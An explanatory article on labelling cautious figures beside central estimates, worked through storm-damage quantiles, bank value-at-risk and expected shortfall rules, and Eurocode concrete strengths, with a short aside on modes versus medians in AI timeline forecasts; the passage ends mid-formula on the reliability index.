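# Reporting cautious figures beside central estimates: institutional conventions and their use for AI risk

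## Central estimates and cautious figures

A central estimate is an author's best single guess, and a cautious figure is a number the author deliberately sets on the pessimistic side of it. Several professions routinely use cautious figures. Banks report a loss that their portfolios should exceed only rarely (value-at-risk), structural engineers base calculations on a strength that nearly all specimens of a material exceed, and British emergency planners prepare for a "reasonable worst-case scenario". Some AI developers have recently begun to treat a new model as dangerous because they cannot rule out that it is.

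People need both central estimates and cautious figures because they use them for different purposes. Suppose a town council owns buildings near the sea. One officer is deciding how much cash to hold against next year's storm damage, so she needs a sum that the damage will probably not exceed. The treasurer is drafting a twenty-year budget and needs an estimate of the total cost of storms. If both use the cautious figure, the treasurer sets aside several times too much. If both use the central estimate, the reserve falls short in nearly one year out of three.

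### A worked example

Suppose the council's yearly storm damage follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the damage follows a bell curve. Damage is low in most years and very high in a few, so the distribution is right-skewed, with a long tail on the right. If the median is £100,000 and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1, damage falls between £37,000 and £272,000 in about two years out of three.

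The median, here 100, has half the outcomes above it and half below. The mean is the average over a great many years, and the ruinous years pull it up to 165. The mode, here 37, is the most likely value, where the curve peaks. A quantile is the value that the outcome falls below with a stated probability. The 95th percentile, for example, is the 95% quantile, here 518. The exceedance probability of a figure is the chance that the outcome is higher, so 518 has an exceedance probability of 5%.

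| Figure | Damage (£ thousand) | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 37 | 84% |
| Median | 100 | 50% |
| Mean | 165 | 31% |
| 90th percentile | 360 | 10% |
| 95th percentile | 518 | 5% |
| 99th percentile | 1,024 | 1% |

If μ is the mean of the logarithm (here ln 100) and σ is its standard deviation (here 1), then the mode is exp(μ − σ²), the median is exp(μ) and the mean is exp(μ + σ²/2). The quantile at probability p is exp(μ + σz), where z is the matching quantile of the standard normal distribution (1.28 for 90%, 1.64 for 95% and 2.33 for 99%).

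### Which number is "the estimate"?

A consultant could honestly give the council £37,000 (the mode), £100,000 (the median) or £165,000 (the mean) as "the estimate". The treasurer should want the mean, because yearly means add up to the expected total, which is about £3.3 million over twenty years. Twenty times the median is £2 million and twenty times the mode is about £740,000, so a budget based on either will probably be too small. The mode would suit a consultant who only wanted the best chance of landing close to next year's actual figure. A quantile can be the best single figure to report when underestimates and overestimates are not equally harmful.

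An accounting rule contains this ambiguity. The international standard on provisions (money that a company sets aside for a debt of uncertain size) requires the company to record its "best estimate". According to IAS Plus' *IAS 37*, that means the most likely amount for a one-off event such as a lawsuit, and the probability-weighted expected value for a large population of events such as warranty claims. The best estimates on a single balance sheet can therefore include both modes and means.

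The choice between mode and mean can change the message of a forecast. In the Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts*, the "central projection" for inflation is the mode, the most likely path, and the Monetary Policy Committee's judgement about skew determines where the mean lies relative to it. In the February 2011 forecast, inflation on the modal path dropped below the 2% target in the third quarter of 2012 and stayed there to the end of the forecast, while on the mean path, as ForexLive reported, it stayed above target for the whole three years. Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected to the Bank's preference for the mode because it understates average inflation over a run of years when the risks lie on the upside, and because it makes sense only for someone with an "all-or-nothing" attitude to error, who minds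 a narrow miss as much as a huge one.

Forecasts about AI have had the same problem. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development takes off in 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team saw 2027 as close to the modal year, and that the lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published. Several newspapers then compared the old modal year with medians, or with the output of a new model run with median settings, and reported a delay. The group objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for AGI (AI that matches top human experts across the board) had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a shift of two or three years, whereas the mismatched comparison gives nearly four. The group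 acknowledged that it had not shown its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

Readers can confuse different kinds of central estimate even when they are carefully labelled. One AI Futures Project table gave the most likely year for AGI as 2029 (Kokotajlo) and 2028 (Lifland), and the median year for a "superhuman coder", a lesser milestone, as 2030 and 2033. The group explained to a puzzled reader that the AGI years were modes and the coder years were medians. When a forecast has a long right tail, its median is later than its mode, so the median for an easier milestone can fall after the mode for a harder one.

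The mean can also fail to exist. A forecaster who gives even a small probability to AGI never arriving has no average arrival date, as the short note *What do you mean by a two-year AGI timeline* points out. They can still give a median, if they think AGI is more likely than not to arrive, or a mean that covers only the cases in which it arrives.

### Three ways of making a figure cautious

Anyone who has a probability distribution can read a quantile off it. The council's officer might pick the 95th percentile and hold £518,000. The figure comes with a probability of being exceeded, which can be checked against later experience. But the far tail depends heavily on assumptions that there are few data to test. If the standard deviation of the logarithm were 1.5 instead of 1, the median would still be 100, but the 99th percentile would rise from 1,024 to about 3,280.

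When nobody trusts a distribution, planners can choose a pessimistic scenario by judgement. The council might plan for a repeat of the worst storm in local memory, on a spring tide, with the sea wall already damaged. Such a scenario is easy to picture and useful for finding out what would break, but it has no exceedance probability unless someone supplies one. US cancer regulators used an extreme scenario of this kind in the 1980s. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculated its "maximum individual risk" for a person who spends their whole life outdoors at the point of highest pollution.

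A safety factor is cruder still, since the council just doubles its estimate. How cautious the result is depends on which estimate it doubles. The chance that damage exceeds the doubled figure is 62% for the mode, 24% for the median and 12% for the mean. Readers therefore learn almost nothing about the risk from "we applied a safety factor of two" unless they also know which estimate the council doubled and how wide the spread around it is.

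Real assessments mix these methods. To estimate how cancer risk rises with dose, the EPA used the largest linear term that the data could not reject at the 95% confidence level. This usually raised the estimate two- or threefold, and occasionally by several orders of magnitude. The 95% covers only statistical error in one part of one model, although the method resembles taking a 95th percentile. It does not measure the chance that the real risk exceeds the final figure, because the agency also assumed a resident who never moves and relied on the most sensitive strain of laboratory animal.

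### Labelled and hidden caution

A cautious figure does little harm to understanding when the author labels it as cautious. When a council paper gives expected damage of £165,000 and a reserve of £518,000, with a 5% chance of needing more, readers can use whichever figure suits their purpose. If the paper instead gives £518,000 as the expected damage, readers cannot recover the central estimate, do not know how much caution the figure already includes, and may well add more.

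When an assessor uses a cautious figure for each factor in a product, the margins multiply. Nichols and Zeckhauser take a risk that is the product of five independent factors and suppose that an assessor uses twice the expected value for each, which gives 32 times the expected risk. In the storm example, suppose the damage is the product of five independent lognormal factors with equal spreads. The 95th percentile of each is then about 2.1 times its median. An analyst who uses the 95th percentile for all five gets damage of about £3.96 million, which the town would exceed about once in 8,500 years. The true 95th percentile of the damage is £518,000.

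Measurement scientists used to overstate their uncertainties to be safe, but gave up the practice. JCGM (2008), the committee behind the international guide to measurement uncertainty, asks laboratories for a best estimate and a realistic evaluation of its uncertainty instead of a "safe" one. Part of the reasoning is that laboratories can't normally tell which direction is safe. An uncertainty that is too small leads people to trust a measurement too much, while one that is too large might lead a factory to scrap good products or buy instruments it doesn't need. Padded values also can't go into the formula that combines several uncertainties into one, so other laboratories can't build on them. For users who want a wide margin, JCGM allows laboratories to multiply the uncertainty by a factor. They must state the factor and apply it only after the realistic evaluation, so that anyone can reverse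 it.

Hidden caution also distorts comparisons between risks. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine a substance A that is truly twice as dangerous as substance B. If assessors overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold, B looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who acts on the figures tightens the wrong limit. They point to a similar case in 1985, when the EPA moved to cut lead in petrol and critics warned that refiners would replace it with benzene, a carcinogen. The agency had extrapolated its benzene risk from workers who breathed more than 1,000 times the ordinary concentration, whereas its lead figures covered only harms near current exposure levels and, for adults, only white men aged 40 to 59. Even so, the estimated benzene risk was small, and the lead rule went ahead. Nichols and Zeckhauser also expected officials who learn that estimates run high to discount them all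 by unrecorded amounts.

People usually defend padded estimates on the grounds that the public is risk-averse. *The Perils of Prudence* argues that risk aversion belongs in the decision instead, just as a householder pays more than the expected loss for fire insurance without believing that the house will burn down. That seems right, but it assumes that assessors could produce a decent expected value. Nichols and Zeckhauser admit that at several critical steps in cancer assessment there was no objective way to judge the probabilities, which left only experts' subjective judgements. Not everyone accepts that the figures ran high, either. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency argued that Congress might be wrong to call risk experts overcautious.

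The case for building caution into the estimate is strongest where the law leaves no other place for it. Under the US Endangered Species Act, the National Marine Fisheries Service must judge whether a fishery is "not likely" to jeopardise a protected species. Justia's *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023) concerns whether the agency may resolve uncertainty in the species' favour by assuming the worst. The Penobscot Bay Pilot's *Federal Court of Appeals rules in favor of Maine lobstermen* quotes the court's answer: "We hold it may not." The judges reasoned that the law requires an empirical judgement of what is likely, and that pessimistic assumptions distort it. *Turning Tides*, a commentary in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, counters that the ruling contradicts what legislators said in 1979 about species on which data are scarce. The court has the better argument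 about the meaning of "likely". But if Congress did want doubtful cases to favour the species, taking caution out of the estimate removes it entirely unless it is added to the decision rule.

President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, criticizes officials for presenting RCP 8.5, a very high-emissions climate scenario, as a likely outcome. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *President Signs EO to Restore Gold Standard Science*, the order requires federal employees to be open about how likely their assumptions are, and to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires it or where these are otherwise pertinent. Ellickson (2025), in *Fool's Gold*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, calls the order a bad-faith attack on science. The openness requirement is good practice whatever the motive. The limit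 on cautious assumptions is more questionable, because a planner may have excellent reasons to prepare for something highly unlikely, and the word "overly" leaves much to the reader's judgment.

### What a complete label contains

A reader can use a cautious figure safely if its label has five items.

1. The quantity. "Cancer risk" could mean the risk to the most exposed person or the number of cases in the whole population, and the two can point to different priorities.
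2. The probability level, normally the exceedance probability. The EPA's phrase for its cancer figures, "plausible upper bound", had none. If the author chose a scenario by judgement and can't attach a probability, the label should admit it.
3. The time period. The council has a 5% chance of damage above £518,000 in any one year. Over twenty independent years, the chance that at least one goes above it is 64%.
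4. The conditions assumed. Conditional forecasts are always "what-if" exercises, as Taylor, in *Central reservations*, a 2026 speech by a member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, put it. He cited the Bank's own finding that much of its peak forecast error after Covid came from energy prices that departed from the assumed path after Russia invaded Ukraine, and from other global factors.
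5. The intended use. The same £518,000 is a sensible reserve and a terrible basis for a long-run budget.

Giving people all this alongside a central estimate need not overwhelm them. The Bank of England's *The Inflation Report projections* faults an older chart for drawing the eye to "an apparently precise central projection". The fan chart that replaced it shades a range that should contain inflation on 90 out of 100 occasions. *Uncertainty Communication* compared fan charts with point forecasts, plain ranges, dot plots and other formats in a survey experiment with experts and UK households. Fan charts did best overall at conveying both the central expectation and the uncertainty.

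A full label for the council would read: "We expect storm damage to council buildings to average £165,000 a year and estimate a 5% chance that next year's damage will exceed £518,000, assuming the buildings don't change and the sea wall stays intact. The higher figure is for setting the cash reserve, and the lower one is for the long-term budget."

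## Value-at-risk in bank regulation

Banks that trade bonds, shares and currencies can lose money when prices move, so supervisors make them keep a cushion of their own money, called capital, to absorb the losses. Since the late 1990s the size of that cushion has depended on a quantile called value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of £14 million should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred.

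Let L be the loss over the period. The VaR at confidence level α is the smallest amount l for which P(L > l) is at most 1 − α. When losses vary smoothly, the VaR is a quantile of the loss, like the 99th percentile in the council's storm table.

VaR entered international capital rules in 1996 through the Basle (now Basel) Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the leading industrial countries. The Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) set out the terms. A bank that wanted to use its own model had to calculate VaR every day, at the 99th percentile, for price movements equivalent to ten trading days, from at least one year of market history. Its capital requirement was the higher of

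- the previous day's VaR, and
- three times the average daily VaR over the preceding sixty business days.

The previous day's VaR sets the capital requirement only when it exceeds three times the recent average, so a bank ordinarily holds capital of at least three times its average VaR.

Many banks objected to the multiplier, and some argued that their models were precise enough to do without one. The Basle Committee replied that capital has to cover losses that build up over a long bad spell, and that models have weaknesses. Market movements have fatter tails than the bell curve, volatility can change abruptly, and end-of-day figures miss trading during the day. Models also handle exceptional events badly and value options by simplified methods. In December 1996 the Basle Committee (1996) confirmed the factor of three. It noted that banks using their own models would still generally need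 less capital than under the standardised formula, which it saw as a proper reward for diversification.

Applying the multiplier to VaR, which is a quantile, gives a figure with no specified probability of being exceeded. If ten-day losses followed a normal distribution, the chance of losing more than three times the 99% VaR would be less than one in 500 billion, so the multiplier is purely an allowance for the model being wrong. Supervisors state the multiplier openly, as JCGM asks laboratories to do with theirs.

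### Calculating VaR from past market movements

The most common method is historical simulation. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014), a Federal Reserve study, examined the daily VaR figures of five large US banks, three of which used the standard version of this method. The standard version has four steps.

1. At the close of business the bank lists its holdings and the market prices and rates that affect their value. A large bank may have several thousand of these "risk factors".
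2. It collects the daily changes in those factors over a past window. The five banks used windows of one to five years, about three on average.
3. It applies each past day's changes to tonight's holdings and records the profit or loss that would follow.
4. It sorts these simulated results and reads off the quantile.

Suppose the window has 500 days and the six largest simulated losses are £31 million, £24 million, £19 million, £17 million, £15 million and £14 million. Five of the 500 losses, or 1%, are above £14 million, so the one-day 99% VaR is £14 million. To get a ten-day figure, the bank can multiply by the square root of ten, which is correct if daily changes are independent and have the same variance. That gives about £44 million. If VaR has been steady for sixty days, the capital requirement is three times the ten-day figure, or about £133 million.

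Historical simulation doesn't assume a bell curve, and it doesn't need a separate model of how shares, currencies and interest rates move together, because each past day supplies all their movements at once. But its estimate depends on a handful of days in the window and can't exceed the loss from the worst one.

The method is also slow to react. Suppose daily results are normally distributed and market volatility doubles overnight. VaR hardly changes at first, because almost all of the 500 days come from the calm period. Losses now exceed it on about 12% of days instead of 1%. A shorter window would adjust faster, but it would give a very low VaR after a quiet spell. The Basle Committee chose a minimum window of one year as a compromise.

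### Backtesting

Backtesting means comparing past cautious figures with what happened. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) sets out the procedure for VaR. Each day the bank compares its one-day VaR with that day's trading result. It doesn't use the capital rule's ten-day period, because traders change the portfolio a great deal in that time. A day when the loss exceeds the VaR is an "exception". Every quarter the bank counts its exceptions over the latest twelve months, or about 250 trading days. A bank with a correct 99% VaR should have 2.5 exceptions on average.

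Through luck, a bank with a good model can have many exceptions and a bank with a bad model can have few. If days are independent and each has probability p of an exception, the chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k), where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The value of p is 1% for a correct model and 2% for a model that covers only 98% of outcomes.

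| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Added to the multiplier of 3 | Chance with true 99% coverage | Chance with true 98% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 0 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 | Yellow | 0.40 | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 0.50 | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 0.65 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 0.75 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 9 | Yellow | 0.85 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 1.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

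A sound model leaves the green zone in about 11% of years. A model with 98% coverage has twice as many exceptions as it should, but stays in the green zone in 44% of years. A model with 97% coverage stays there in only 13% of years. The Basle Committee found that no single cut-off would pass nearly all good models and fail nearly all bad ones, so it created an intermediate yellow zone.

The penalties are meant to restore roughly the intended level of caution. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage instead of 99%, and under a normal distribution the 99th percentile is about 1.14 times the 98th, so the multiplier rises from 3 to about 3.4. In the yellow zone the supervisor presumes that the increase applies, but the bank can try to show that its model is fundamentally sound and that it was unlucky. In the red zone the multiplier rises to 4 almost automatically.

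Two features make the test more lenient than it looks. Banks' trading results often include fees and commissions, which are normally positive and can conceal a loss larger than the VaR. The Basle Committee therefore urged banks to run a cleaner version too, which recalculates the day's result as if the previous evening's holdings had not changed. The test also flags only an excess of exceptions. A bank with none for years stays in the green zone, although its VaR is almost certainly too high, which raises the capital it must hold.

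### The exceptions of 2007–09

Before the crisis, banks' VaR figures were much too high. O'Brien and Szerszen found almost no exceptions in the years before June 2007, and the average VaR was roughly twice the level that would have produced exceptions on 1% of days. Fee income explains part of the gap. UBS had no exceptions from 1998 to the middle of 2007, more than 2,000 trading days. If its 99% VaR had been correct and exceptions independent from day to day, the chance of this would have been less than one in 500 million.

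FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* reported that UBS had 16 exceptions at the 99% level in the third quarter of 2007, after markets turned. A correct VaR would have produced fewer than one. Credit Suisse had seven, after two in the first half of the year. Bear Stearns, an American investment bank, had ten at the 95% level, when about three were expected. Counts from different banks are hard to compare because European banks calculated VaR at 99% and most US banks at 95%, according to *Exceptions to the rule* in Risk.net.

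In the Federal Reserve data, VaR for all five banks is on the same 99% basis. From June 2007, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days at three of the banks (about 7 to 10 exceptions in a 250-day year), 5% of days at a fourth (about 12) and 10% at the fifth (about 25).

| Bank | Period | VaR level | Exceptions | Expected from a correct VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | Third quarter 2007 | 99% | 16 | 0.6 |
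| Credit Suisse | Third quarter 2007 | 99% | 7 | 0.6 |
| Bear Stearns | Third quarter 2007 | 95% | 10 | 3 |
| Three large US banks | Crisis, from June 2007 | 99% | 7–10 a year | 2.5 a year |
| Two large US banks | Crisis, from June 2007 | 99% | 12 and 25 a year | 2.5 a year |

Over the calm years and the crisis combined, the exception rate at four of the five US banks was statistically indistinguishable from 1%. The long-run count alone would not have shown that these banks' VaR figures were too high for years and then too low in the crisis, when nearly all the exceptions occurred. A good cautious figure must have the right number of exceptions, and they must be spread out over time, because a bank that could easily survive ten exceptions in four years can fail after ten in a fortnight.

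Slow adjustment explains much of the failure. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the banks took months to raise their VaR after volatility jumped. They also tried an alternative that re-estimates volatility each day from the bank's own recent results. It produced fewer exceptions in the crisis, though still too many, and they did not bunch together. Because it uses only the bank's total profit and loss, it can't show managers which holdings are risky. Campbell reports in *The risk of value-at-risk* that VaR at the major banks rose sharply over 2008, and most sharply in the last quarter. A capital rule based on recent VaR therefore requires the most new capital just after the losses, when banks find it hardest to raise.

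Multiplying VaR does not correct for a risk that the model leaves out. If the model records a position as nearly riskless, tripling the position's VaR still gives a figure close to zero. UBS reported a net loss of 20.9 billion Swiss francs for 2008, mainly from losses and write-downs on US property and other credit positions in its fixed income trading business. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), an investigation into the bank's earlier write-downs, concluded that the bank had not recognised major risks until the crisis unfolded.

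Banks seem to have gone back to overstating VaR after the crisis. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, extended the US study past the crisis and found VaR overly conservative again. Tran and Tran, in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, found the same pattern at seven large international banks, except that results during the crisis were mixed and some banks inflated VaR even then. Exceptions rose again when volatility returned after 2021, according to *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes*.

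### Losses beyond the threshold

Even a perfectly accurate VaR is only a threshold, and it doesn't show how large losses beyond that threshold could be. For example, portfolio A might have a 2% chance of losing £10 million over the next day and otherwise lose nothing, while portfolio B has a 1.2% chance of losing £10 million and a 0.8% chance of losing £200 million.

Both have a 99% VaR of £10 million. A has a 2% chance of losing money, which is above the permitted 1%, so its VaR is more than zero, but it has no chance of losing more than £10 million. B has a 0.8% chance of losing more than £10 million, which is within the permitted 1%. B's VaR would be the same if its £200 million loss were £2 billion.

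Expected shortfall (ES) closes the gap. It is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases. At the 97.5% level, that fraction is the worst 2.5%. For A, the worst 2.5% consists of the 2% of cases with a £10 million loss and another 0.5% with no loss:

ES of A = (2% × £10m + 0.5% × £0) / 2.5% = £8m

For B it consists of the 0.8% with a £200 million loss, the 1.2% with a £10 million loss, and 0.5% with none:

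ES of B = (0.8% × £200m + 1.2% × £10m + 0.5% × £0) / 2.5% = £68.8m

Expected shortfall (ES) puts B's risk at 8.6 times A's, whereas VaR treated the portfolios as equal. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, the current rulebook, defines ES as the average of all losses exceeding the VaR at the given level. The 97.5% VaR of both portfolios is zero, so a literal reading would average only the cases with a loss and give £10 million and £86 million. The Basel definition gives the same result as averaging the worst 2.5% of outcomes when losses vary smoothly, but the two can differ when losses are concentrated at a few values.

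VaR can also penalise diversification. Suppose a bank holds two independent loans, each with a 0.7% chance of losing £10 million. Each loan alone has a 99% VaR of zero, but the pair has a 99% VaR of £10 million because the chance of at least one loss is about 1.4%. A bank that adds up the VaR of its separate desks could therefore get a total below the VaR of the whole bank. This can't happen with ES. The 99% ES is £7 million for each loan and about £10 million for the pair, which is less than the £14 million sum.

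### From stressed VaR to expected shortfall

Supervisors modified VaR before they replaced it. In 2009 the Basel Committee added a second figure, stressed VaR, to the capital requirement. A bank calculates it like ordinary VaR, from its current holdings, but uses market movements from a past year of severe turmoil. Capital therefore no longer falls to a very low level just because the last few years were quiet. According to Zanders' *Challenges with VaR models in a turbulent market*, the penalty for backtesting exceptions multiplies both the ordinary and the stressed VaR.

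Stressed VaR combines two of the methods described earlier, the quantile and the pessimistic scenario. Its 99% confidence level holds only if the bad year recurs. Nobody assigns that a probability, so a supervisor can't say how often losses should exceed a stressed VaR, and counting exceptions in a normal year wouldn't test whether the figure is accurate.

In January 2016 the Committee adopted a wider revision, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, which replaces VaR with ES for setting capital. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets the ES level at 97.5%. For a bell curve, the 97.5% ES is almost the same as the 99% VaR (2.34 standard deviations against 2.33), but it is higher when the tail is fat. In the council's storm example, the 99th percentile is £1.02 million and the 97.5% ES is about £1.11 million.

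The calculation builds the stress in from the start. The bank searches a history that goes back at least to 2007 for the twelve months that would have hurt its present portfolio most. Many risk factors don't have data that old, so it uses a smaller set that does, and then scales the result up:

ES for capital = ES(smaller set, stress year) × ES(full set, latest year) / ES(smaller set, latest year)

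The ratio can't go below one. The starting horizon is still ten days, but the bank must allow more time for holdings that are hard to sell in a crisis. Large companies' share prices get ten days, the credit risk on low-rated corporate bonds gets sixty, and some exotic credit positions get 120.

If a risk factor has too few real market prices to be modelled, the bank must use a stress scenario at least as prudent as the expected shortfall (ES) calculation. If it can't produce a scenario that the supervisor accepts, it must use the maximum possible loss. A single capital requirement can therefore include an average of tail losses, a scenario based on judgement and a maximum possible loss.

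### Why supervisors still count VaR exceptions

Banks that use ES to set capital still backtest with VaR. The Basel Committee defines backtesting as the comparison of daily profits and losses with "model-generated VaR measures". VaR is easy to check because each day's loss either exceeds it or does not, and a correct model has a known probability of an exceedance. ES is an average of rare, large losses, so checking it requires the sizes of those losses, and few occur in a year.

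Portfolio B shows how noisy the check is. Its true ES is £68.8 million, but the worst 2.5% of 250 days is only about six days. About 13% of years contain no £200 million loss. A typical year of that kind has three £10 million losses, and its worst six or so days average roughly £5 million, which is less than even A's true ES of £8 million. About one year in twenty contains five or more £200 million losses, and the average is then £160 million or more. A supervisor with one year of data could not reliably tell a correct ES from one that was several times too low. O'Brien and Szerszen cite earlier work showing that ES needs a larger sample than VaR for the same accuracy. When they estimated ES for the banks they studied, the figures were reasonably close before the crisis and too low during it.

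A second difficulty with ES is that competing models are harder to rank. Quantile forecasts have a fair scoring rule. For a 99% VaR, give the forecaster 99 penalty points for each pound by which the loss exceeds the forecast, and one point for each pound by which it falls short. Over the long run, the forecaster who reports the true quantile gets the fewest points. No scoring rule does the same for ES alone, although some do for VaR and ES reported as a pair. Supervisors can still test a single ES model.

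Counting VaR exceptions is a sensible second best, but it doesn't test the figure used to set capital. B would lose £200 million about twice a year. That is fewer than the 2.5 exceptions expected, so a bank holding B would stay in the green zone in 95% of years. Under the 1996 framework, supervisors were supposed to be more concerned about exceptions far above the VaR, but the zones depend only on the number of exceptions.

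For some risks, the record is too short to backtest a model by counting exceptions. Banks must also hold capital against the default of companies whose bonds and shares they trade, which they calculate using a one-year VaR at 99.9%. A bank would need 2,500 years of results to expect 2.5 exceptions. The Basel Committee accepts that robust direct validation "will not be possible" and asks for stress tests, sensitivity analyses and scenarios that go beyond past events. Insurers face a milder form of the same problem with their 99.5% one-year standard, and it also arises in backtesting AI forecasts.

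### Where the rules stand

The Committee finalised its revision in January 2019 and planned for it to apply from January 2022, but later moved the date to January 2023. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2026), adopted on 4 June 2026, describes how far the main jurisdictions had implemented the revision by then.

| Jurisdiction | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Union | Binding capital rules start on 1 January 2027, after two postponements, with temporary relief to the end of 2029 |
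| United Kingdom | Standardised approach expected from 2027, internal models from 2028 |
| United States | Revised proposal published on 19 March 2026 for a 90-day consultation, with no start date |

Canada and Japan already apply the new standards. In the jurisdictions that do not yet apply them, large banks still use their own models to calculate capital from VaR and stressed VaR, more than ten years after the Committee agreed to replace these measures.

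Under the EU's relief measures, banks may calculate the new ES-based requirement weekly instead of daily. A test that compares each desk's modelled profits and losses with its real ones will serve only for monitoring, because the European Commission found that desks were failing it for reasons that do not necessarily reflect bad models. Banks whose requirements would rise under the new rules can apply a multiplier that cancels the increase. The Commission says it wants to keep European banks on equal terms with foreign competitors, above all American ones. Supervisors in 1996 multiplied the banks' figure by three because they distrusted the models, whereas the European multiplier lowers the figure for reasons unrelated to how much a bank might lose. That may be defensible as trade policy, but it makes the capital figure harder to interpret as a measure of risk.

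### What a published VaR leaves out

Neither the Basel definition of VaR nor the capital formula includes a central estimate. This matters little for most trading, because the expected profit or loss over one day is usually small compared with the VaR, so readers can assume a central estimate of about zero. VaR is reported with a count of past exceptions, the days when losses exceeded it, which readers can use to check whether it was as cautious as claimed.

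The omission matters more when losses are rare and large. A's expected loss is £0.2 million a day and B's is £1.72 million. A bank that published the mean beside the VaR would have shown that something was wrong with B, even without calculating ES.

Common descriptions of VaR make the omission worse. The Basel Committee calls it "a measure of the worst expected loss", and FX Markets explained exceptions as days when losses passed "the maximum loss expected at a certain probability level". A reader could easily conclude from either phrase that the bank doesn't expect to lose more. VaR is actually the smallest loss in the worst 1% of outcomes, and portfolio B loses twenty times its VaR about once every 125 trading days. Professionals wrote these descriptions, so they don't show what investors believed. But O'Brien and Szerszen report that criticism of VaR became fierce in the crisis because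 it had given little warning of how large and frequent the losses would be, though even an accurate VaR isn't meant to show their size.

Supervisors also read too much into exceptions, which they had traditionally treated as an early warning of weak risk models. *Exceptions to the rule* concluded from the crisis that exceptions can't predict which banks will fail.

A VaR disclosure usually gives the quantity, the probability and the period, which are three of the five items a complete label needs. It tends to give less detail about the conditions, which matter most when markets change. The bank in the historical simulation example could write: "If tomorrow resembles the last 500 trading days, there is a 1% chance that we will lose more than £14 million on tonight's holdings. On the five days in that period when we would have lost more, the average loss would have been £21 million."

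## Design strengths in engineering

A published VaR usually has no central estimate beside it. Structural engineers keep both a cautious figure and a central estimate for the same material, name them separately and use them in different calculations. In Europe they follow the Eurocodes, a set of standards for buildings, bridges and other structures. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN), whose members are the national standards bodies, publishes them.

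### One concrete, three strengths

The strength of concrete varies between batches made from the same recipe. Laboratories measure it by crushing cylinders that have hardened for 28 days, and report it in megapascals (MPa), or newtons per square millimetre. For a common grade called C30/37, CEN's *Eurocode 2* (2004), the standard for concrete structures, gives a mean strength of 38 MPa and a characteristic strength of 30 MPa. A characteristic value is a cautious figure. For strength it is usually the 5% quantile, so about one cylinder in twenty should be weaker than 30 MPa. To check that a structure will not collapse, an engineer divides the characteristic value by a safety factor of 1.5, which gives a design value of 20 MPa.

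| Figure | Strength (MPa) | Where it comes from | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 38 | Characteristic strength plus 8 | Predicting stiffness and sag |
| Characteristic | 30 | 5% quantile of cylinder tests | Ordering and checking concrete |
| Design | 20 | Characteristic strength divided by 1.5 | Checking against collapse |

Engineers need the mean to predict how far a floor will sag, because errors in either direction cause trouble. A builder who gives a beam a slight upward curve to cancel the sag needs the best estimate of it. CEN's *EN 1990:2002* (2002), the Eurocode on the basis of structural design, specifies mean values for stiffness, and Eurocode 2 calculates the stiffness of concrete from its mean strength.

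Buyers specify the characteristic strength when they order concrete. Anyone can check it by crushing sample cylinders and counting how many fall below that strength, much as a bank counts the days when its losses exceed its value-at-risk figure.

For an accident such as an explosion, Eurocode 2 recommends a factor of 1.2, which gives a design strength of 25 MPa, because a severe accident and unusually weak concrete are unlikely to coincide. CEN also lets each country choose a coefficient between 0.8 and 1.0 for the effects of long-term loading. The figure of 20 MPa uses a coefficient of 1.0, and a country that chooses 0.85 uses 17 MPa.

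In the name C30/37, both numbers are characteristic strengths of the same concrete. The 30 is for cylinders and the 37 is for cubes, which give higher results. The 37 is easily mistaken for the mean. A reader who knows the convention can estimate the mean by adding 8 MPa to the 30, so the caution can be undone, as JCGM wanted for measurement uncertainties. But CEN uses the same 8 MPa for every grade as a rule of thumb. A plant whose cylinders have a standard deviation of only 3 MPa can meet the 30 MPa requirement with a mean of 35 MPa rather than 38.

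Engineers use cautious figures for loads too. The characteristic snow or wind load has a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year. If years are independent, the chance of exceeding it at least once in 50 years is 64%. Engineers therefore multiply characteristic loads by a safety factor, usually 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones.

Suppose a short column must carry 800 kilonewtons (kN) of permanent load and 480 kN from people and furniture. The design load is 1.35 × 800 + 1.5 × 480 = 1,800 kN. At a design strength of 20 newtons per square millimetre, the column needs a cross-section of 90,000 square millimetres, such as a square with 300 mm sides, if the engineer ignores the steel bars. At the mean strength, a column of that size would carry 3,420 kN, about 2.7 times the 1,280 kN load before factors are applied.

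### The reliability index

The column stands as long as its resistance R (the load it can carry) is greater than the load effect E. Both are uncertain. If they are independent and normally distributed, with means μ and standard deviations σ, the reliability index is

β = (μR − μE) / √(σR² + σE²)

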